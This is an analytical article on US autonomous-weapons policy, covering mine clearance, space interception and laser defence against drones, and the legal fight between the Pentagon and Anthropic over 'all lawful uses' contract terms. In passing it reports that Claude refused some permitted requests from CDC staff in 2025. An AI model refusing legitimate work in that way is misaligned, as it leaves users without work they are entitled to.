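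The policy on minesweepers is not entirely clear. The directive excludes mines but not machines that destroy them. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which may cover a minesweeper. If the department treats an explosive-carrying minesweeper as a weapon, none of the exemptions fits well, since a mine on the seabed is not a sudden or massed attack. Mine clearance, the least controversial of Michael's cases, might then need approval from three senior officials. They could easily give it, but an exemption for mine clearance would be a sensible addition to the new directive.

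### Intercepting missiles from space

In Michael's second case, a Chinese hypersonic missile is ten minutes from an American city and could kill a million people. An interceptor in orbit can shoot it down, but "a human might not be able to react in time".

Michael's case is stronger than his ten-minute figure suggests. Ten minutes is enough time for a trained officer to approve one shot, but a space-based interceptor may have to hit the missile while its rocket is still burning, which lasts roughly three to five minutes for a long-range missile. If detection takes 45 seconds and the interceptor needs two minutes to arrive, a three-minute burn leaves 15 seconds for the decision. An officer could approve a single shot in that time, but would struggle with a salvo or with any doubt about what the sensors had detected.

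As in the minesweeping case, the target is an object, but an error could be much worse. The system might fire at a rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts. Such a mistake is realistic, since in 1995 Russian warning crews briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Automatic shots at another nuclear power's rocket could also start the crisis the system exists to prevent. But if the system failed to fire at a real missile, the missile could destroy a city. That outcome is so much worse than a mistaken shot that most people would probably accept some false alarms, provided that the system fires only at objects on a course towards the United States.

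The directive permits this weapon but very likely requires senior review. The exemption for defensive weapons covers "local defense" of staffed bases. A network of interceptors that guards a continent is hardly local, and a weapon that nobody can stop does not qualify. Michael also said that when he put his three cases to Anthropic, its leaders accepted the other two but were unsure about this one.

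People could keep some control even here by leaving the automatic mode off in normal times and switching it on in a crisis, or by limiting it to launches from certain areas. The machine would then make only the last decision.

### Lasers against a drone swarm

In the third case, thousands of drones fly at a military base. Software separates the dangerous drones from the decoys, and a laser shoots down the dangerous ones.

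The time a base has to stop a drone attack depends on how far away it detects the drones and how fast they fly. If it detects 100 drones 3 kilometres away and they fly at 30 metres a second, they arrive in 100 seconds. A person who takes five seconds to approve each shot can approve shots at only 20 of them in that time, and the other 80 get through.

| Detected at | Speed | Time to arrival | Shots one person can approve |
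|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 30 m/s | 33 seconds | 6 |
| 3 km | 50 m/s | 60 seconds | 12 |
| 3 km | 30 m/s | 100 seconds | 20 |
| 10 km | 30 m/s | 333 seconds | 66 |

The laser may be just as slow as the person, so this argument for removing the person may not be decisive. The laser has to hold its beam on one spot until the drone burns, which can take several seconds. If it takes five, one laser can destroy only 20 drones before the rest arrive. An operator who approves the next target while the beam is on the current one would reduce that total by just one.

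When the base has more weapons, human approval limits how many drones it can destroy. Five such lasers could destroy all 100 drones by themselves, but only about 20 if one person had to approve each shot. The base could add four operators, or it could let one person approve the whole swarm at once. The directive allows the second option. Its definition of a specific target group includes "a particular flight of enemy aircraft", and a semi-autonomous weapon may determine when to fire at each member. If one person took five seconds to approve the swarm, the five lasers could destroy 95 drones in the remaining 95 seconds with a human still in the loop.

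Approving a group of targets at once works only if the operator can tell that all of them are hostile. If friendly drones are in the same sky, or new attackers keep arriving from other directions, a supervised automatic weapon is the better choice. It also has the clearest support in the directive, which exempts a laser from senior review if it defends a crewed base from a massed attack, fires only at drones and has an operator who can stop it.

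An attack by thousands of drones, as Michael described, strengthens the case for automation but makes the laser less useful. If a laser needs five seconds per drone, stopping 2,000 drones in 100 seconds would take 100 lasers. Against an attack that size, a base would want weapons that affect many drones at once, such as jammers or high-power microwaves.

A mistake here would usually destroy a machine, but it could also kill people. A beam that misses can blind a pilot or damage an aircraft behind the target. Defensive weapons have killed friendly crews before. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American jet for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

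### Laser weapons in practice

The main argument for lasers is cost. A 50-kilowatt beam held for five seconds delivers 250 kilojoules. Even if the laser turns only a third of its electricity into light, the shot uses about 0.2 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few cents. A Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million. But the laser itself is expensive, and the cost per drone depends on how many drones the laser destroys before it wears out.

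Range is the other limit. Lasers small enough for a truck reach a few kilometres in clear air, and fog, rain and dust scatter the beam. Michael listed both cost and range among the unsolved engineering problems.

In the United States, the department also has to keep laser beams away from other aircraft. Michael told the Tampa audience that it was working with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civilian airspace, and the Federal Communications Commission to allow the use of lasers in places such as the border. In February 2026, according to news reports, the FAA abruptly closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, in a dispute over a counter-drone laser that border officers had fired at what turned out to be a party balloon. Later that month, the military reportedly used a laser to shoot down a drone that belonged to the border agency. Both incidents appear to have been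 failures of identification and coordination between agencies, which a faster weapon would not have prevented.

In a 28 September memo, Hegseth told the people who approve such weapons to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). He singled out radio-frequency permissions and safety reviews. He also wants the department to approve tested software for its networks in days or weeks instead of months.

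A corrected version of the guidance, dated 5 November, told officials to record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the department's counter-drone task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The concern is reasonable, since drones do fly over American bases and slow reviews leave troops exposed, but the rule is one-sided. Reviewers must account for delaying a dangerous laser, while neither report mentions a matching record for approving one too quickly. This imbalance matters more because supervised base defences skip the senior review, which leaves the ordinary safety and legal checks as the main ones.

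### From objects to people

All three of Michael's cases are defensive, and all three aim at things. Both features make a human decision easier to give up.

Objects are easier to identify than people. Software can recognise a missile by its speed and path, because hardly anything else moves like one. A person's status depends on what he or she is doing. The law of war protects civilians who take no part in the fighting and soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A man with a rifle may be a lawful target one minute and protected the next, and software would have to recognise that change from a drone's camera, perhaps through smoke.

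Defenders also have less choice about timing, because the enemy determines how long they have to respond when a swarm attacks a base. An attacker can normally wait, look again or call off the strike, so the argument that a person is too slow is much weaker for attacks.

A serious practical argument for autonomy in attack is that a drone that can choose its own targets can continue its mission when jamming cuts it off from its pilot. Neither account of the panel has Michael making this argument. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls dependence on a radio link the one critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. Lock-on software and optical fibre solve part of the problem while a person still chooses the target. Letting the drone choose would help most against targets that nobody can see at launch, such as a missile launcher hidden behind enemy lines.

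The line between objects and people is also not always clear, because equipment such as tanks and supply trucks can have crews. A rule that let weapons select any "materiel" target would let them kill the people inside. Michael's cases avoid this problem because mines, missiles and small drones carry nobody.

His examples do defeat one position, that a person must approve every shot in every circumstance. Few serious critics hold it.

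### Admiral Bradley's promise

A day before Michael spoke, Admiral Bradley answered a question about AI that finds targets for his troops by promising that there would "always be a human in the loop", White and Schogol reported. He added that his command does not let computers order or carry out lethal actions.

Bradley was mostly talking about raids and strikes in which his forces decide to kill someone, while Michael was mostly talking about defences against machines. A person could hold both views by requiring a human decision for lethal force and letting software shoot down drones.

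The conflict comes from the word "always" in Bradley's promise. Special operators also live on bases that drones attack. If the promise covers the defences of those bases, a supervised automatic laser would break it, because the laser's operator is on the loop and does not approve its shots. Bradley probably did not mean to rule out such weapons, but he made no exception for them.

His reasoning also set a looser standard than his promise. He compared AI to the first stone thrown from a sling, which the thrower had to trust to hit its target. But the thrower had chosen that target himself, while a commander who releases a drone to search for a target also trusts the machine to choose it. If having a human in the loop only means that a person chose to use the weapon and trusts it, nearly every autonomous weapon meets that standard.

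The difference could soon matter in Bradley's command. Gallego sent a copy of his letter, care of SOCOM, to Lieutenant General Stephen Marks, the director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group tests swarms, where approving each attack would be hardest. Bradley's promise states his intent as commander, and his successor could drop it without changing any rule.

### The case for binding limits

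The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, called in 2021 for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the kinds of target and on where, how long and how often they may attack, with a person able to intervene in time.

In September 2025, 42 states told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that they favour a similar standard, "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Australia was not among them. NATO's principles use the softer phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to the Pentagon's wording. Britain uses "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" in another.

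Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems these weapons raise. Campaigners make several arguments for a ban on targeting people:

- *Law.* An attacker has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. A commander who launches a self-selecting weapon does not know whom it will attack, or who will be standing nearby, so nobody makes that judgement about the actual attack.
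- *Accountability.* If the weapon kills the wrong person, the commander can say that the software chose, the maker that the commander misused it, and the programmer that nobody could have foreseen it.
- *Dignity.* A machine that kills a person because a pattern matched has not understood that it is taking a life.
- *Scale.* If attacks no longer need people to approve them, a small group could kill on a scale that now takes an army.

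Events in 2026 have strengthened another argument, for a treaty or statute rather than an internal policy like the directive. A president can order a rewrite of the directive in 90 days, and the deputy secretary can waive its senior review. A treaty or statute is much harder to change in the middle of a war, when the temptation to change it is greatest.

Defenders of the US position reply that the law of war already binds anyone who uses these weapons, and that people make terrible mistakes too. By most accounts, the Minab school strike had a human decision behind it. A machine does not panic or want revenge, and it may one day tell a fighter from a farmer more reliably than a tired soldier can. If that happened, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. This argument is strong in principle but needs evidence. The only public accuracy figures for the Pentagon's own recognition software, from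 2024, were well below those of human analysts, and they measured how well it recognized objects rather than people.

The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That establishes who should answer for a mistake but gives the operator no means of preventing one, and punishing people for outcomes they could not foresee is unjust and deters nobody. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the flexible US standard means in practice that operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override a system. The directive does not clearly require all of that while a weapon is operating, and it also covers weapons whose operators cannot override them. If it did clearly require it, the United States and the 42 states would have much less to disagree about.

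The hardest objection to a ban is that enemies will not comply. CSIS reported that Russia has come closest to full autonomy with its V2U drone, although the same paper is inconsistent about whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous weapon. Inspectors would also struggle to verify a ban, because a software update could turn a lock-on drone into one that selects its own targets without any visible change. A treaty would not eliminate Russian drones, but it could still discourage exports and give soldiers a clear reason to refuse an order, as bans on other weapons have done even though some states ignored them.

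The ban on targeting people is the strongest part of the campaign, and Michael's examples are not arguments against it. The Red Cross's rules would allow a supervised laser and probably a minesweeper, but the space interceptor only if someone could stop it in time.

### Repairing the definitions

CSIS proposes widening the definition of "autonomous weapon system" to include software that directs weapons. It argues that the important decision is moving from the drone to the program that assigns targets to hundreds of drones. Under the current text, a department lawyer could review each drone as semi-autonomous, since it attacks only the targets it is assigned, and overlook that a program assigned them. The directive's definition can already cover such a program if one reads "weapon system" broadly, but saying so explicitly would prevent an easy evasion.

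The CSIS proposal goes too far by also including any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". That could cover a program that forecasts the weather for a bombing raid, or decision-support software whose every suggestion a person reviews. The senior officials would have far too many systems to examine and would probably examine them badly. A better test is whether a person makes a fresh decision between the software's choice and the attack.

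Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing terms instead of replacing them. One advantage is that programme managers and lawyers already know them. The word "appropriate" most needs clarifying, since it could mean an approval for every shot or a single decision made hours before.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the phrase more specific in June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the committee's draft of the annual defence bill would keep the phrase but require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets, and the department would log failures and near misses. The draft would also write the senior review into law. Several senators introduced their own bills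 around the same time, including the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), dated 8 June, two days before the committee finished its draft.

The committee's draft would in effect make a human on the loop the legal minimum. It would still allow Michael's laser and minesweeper. It would also allow his space interceptor if its designers gave someone a way to stop it, though with only 15 seconds to act, that person might have little practical ability to do so. A drone that hunts on its own after losing its radio link would be much harder to defend under such a law. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon and mainly requires it to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind.

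## Who sets the limits on military AI

Michael wants elected government to decide how the military may use AI, and he wants suppliers to accept every use the law allows. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, insisted on two limits of its own. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered Claude removed from Pentagon systems. By December one federal court had ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon.

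The Tampa panel's examples of mines, missiles and drone swarms come from this dispute. Michael told the Hudson Institute that when he put the laser case to Anthropic's leaders during contract talks, they replied, "We'll give you that one." Only his version of the exchange is public. He objected mainly to having to ask, because he could not foresee every case that might arise in so large a department.

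### How the talks broke down

The fullest account of the talks is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on both sides' emails. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than the public. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat those limits as a security risk at the time. It cleared Anthropic for top secret work and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

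That autumn the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Michael from December to March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

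In January, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic executive then asked a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. Michael took this as a sign that the company might one day disable its software, although Amodei assured the department that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Hegseth's AI strategy memo, issued the same month, required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

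On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while the second implies that the government needs it.

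Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using the company's technology, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the following morning, while Claude was still part of Maven.

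The talks continued even then. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memo describing Anthropic as "a hostile party". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Officials more typically apply the "supply-chain risk" label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The department had used two different laws to apply it to Anthropic, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

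| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
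| Result | Designation set aside | Designation remains in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. Her ruling also covered Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans.

The appeals court saw the department's motive differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured AI regulation. The majority also held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

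Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deceptive acts, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. In both rulings, the judges considered only what the government may do to a company that insists on limits like Anthropic's, not whether those limits were wise.

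### What "lawful use" leaves open

A use is lawful if no binding rule in the Constitution, a statute, a treaty or a regulation forbids it. A supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" gives up the right to add its own prohibitions. It gives up more where the law forbids less, and the law has large gaps on both of Anthropic's subjects.

US law mostly does not address human control of autonomous weapons. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, but no US statute requires a person to approve each attack. Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy, which its leaders can rewrite. The phrase "lawful use" also leaves unclear whether a use that violates the directive, but no statute, would breach the contract.

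The law on surveillance is unsettled. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but it did not say whether an agency may buy similar data from a commercial broker. In 2021 the department's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought such data, some of it about Americans, and did not believe it needed a warrant. Its staff had searched the data on Americans five times in two and a half years.

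AI could remove the practical limit on such searches. If an analyst needs an hour to work out one person's habits from location records, studying 100,000 people takes 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Software could do it in days. Buying the records would be as lawful as before, but the effect on privacy would be far greater.

The department's own lawyers first decide what is lawful, often in secret, and a court can correct them only if somebody affected finds out and sues. Anthropic also could not have checked, because it cannot see the department's prompts.

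### Michael's argument and the replies

At Hudson, Michael argued for the "all lawful uses" standard from four premises:

1. The department already obeys the law, so it needs no extra limits from a supplier.
2. Nobody can list every use of AI in advance.
3. A supplier that can make a tool stop working during an operation endangers troops.
4. Elected government, not a company, should set the limits.

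Anthropic responds to the first premise by arguing that obeying the law is not enough where the law lags behind the technology. Michael answered that the department "doesn't do domestic surveillance" and that statutes such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) forbid it. His answer is too sweeping, because the National Security Agency is part of the department, and when it intercepts foreigners' messages under FISA, it also collects those of Americans who write to them.

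In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a radio station. The second assurance is hard to reconcile with Michael's space interceptor. But if the department wanted neither use, Anthropic's limits should have made little difference to it. Michael's best answer is that neither "mass surveillance" nor "autonomous warfare" has a clear boundary, so an officer would have to worry about how a company reads the contract as well as about the law.

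The second premise is true, but Anthropic doesn't need to dispute it, because the company could forbid the two kinds of use it objected to without listing all the others. Borderline cases are harder. Michael told the California court that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. That would be absurd with a missile ten minutes away. But a contract could let the department decide doubtful cases immediately and leave any dispute until later.

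Anthropic disputes the third premise most directly, and the court record supports its position on software already in use. Once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down, and the department tests each new version before approving it. The government did not contest any of this in Lin's court. Yet in June Michael still warned of "a guardrail or a classifier that stops working in a time of need".

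A weaker version of the premise is better supported, because Anthropic trains each new model and training affects which requests a model refuses. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because they were using the commercial version, a problem Anthropic then worked to fix. The appeals court relied on Anthropic's influence over future versions, reasoning that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

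But every AI company has that influence. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic. Having several suppliers is a better protection, because no single one can then leave troops without a tool. Michael said at Hudson that the department should never have relied on a single supplier and would always keep two or three.

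On the fourth premise, the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but he disputed that declining to sell a product for certain purposes is such a decision. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the department in court, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may decline the government's business. He objects to a supplier providing a critical tool while keeping control over its lawful military uses.

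Thayer's distinction is somewhat persuasive. Replacing Claude on the classified networks took months, so Anthropic's limits would have bound the military well into a war. The seller's freedom to choose is a much stronger argument when the buyer can easily go elsewhere. But Amodei had offered to help the department switch, and it could have accepted without labeling the company a security risk.

The premise also depends on elected government having set some limits. Michael said he was "perfectly happy" to take new surveillance risks to Congress. But until Congress acts, the Pentagon writes most of the rules meant to restrain its own use of autonomous weapons. The "any lawful use" requirement came from a Hegseth memo, not a statute.

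Anthropic's last argument, that a maker knows where its model is unreliable, applies mainly to weapons. The department can test this technical claim, and a limit based on it should end once a model passes. The maker's warning is valuable because the maker knows which failures to look for, but it can give that warning without having a veto. For the surveillance limit, no test can show how much the government should be allowed to know about its citizens. Michael is right that legislators should decide, but they have not yet done so, which leaves the concern unresolved.

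Michael himself expects AI companies to use some judgement. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that, eight days before the Hudson event, he said they "have a responsibility" to be careful about the "weaponization potential" of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. He was talking about misuse by others, and one can consistently trust the department more than criminals. But his remark still implies that a company remains responsible for its model after selling it.

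### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Hegseth's January memo implies that those suppliers have all accepted "any lawful use" or will have to, but their full contracts are not public.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban and published part of the text. It lets the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the department relaxes Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, that limit relaxes too. After criticism, OpenAI added a term barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, which is closer to what Anthropic had wanted.

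OpenAI also said it would provide the models only through the cloud and run its own safety software. Amodei called this "safety layer" "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was writing about a rival that had just won the business. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the department gave it more technical control over a working model than Anthropic ever had over Claude. That is hard to reconcile with the fear that a supplier might interfere during an operation.

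### The June order and action in Congress

On 5 June President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. In the same memorandum, he told the department to update Directive 3000.09 and to adopt only "controllable" AI. Three days earlier, he had issued a separate executive order on the security of AI models, which sets up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity problems. Under a voluntary programme, which Michael described as part of the same effort, companies give the government 30 days to examine powerful new models.

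The June memorandum comes from an elected president, so it meets Michael's test. But it gives suppliers and citizens little lasting assurance, because this president or the next can change it without a vote.

Congress has so far mostly asked to be informed. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to notify lawmakers within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires the department to report regularly, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, but neither provision forbids a weapon.

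The fiscal 2027 bill could go further, though no final version appears to have become law by early December. If it kept the Senate committee's requirement that operators be able to stop an autonomous weapon, weapons that nobody could stop would become unlawful, which would narrow every "all lawful uses" contract. Suppliers would have less reason to write their own limits, and the department could not avoid the rule by changing suppliers.

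In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" without a separate surveillance clause therefore lets the department use its models to search such data, unless a court rules the practice illegal.
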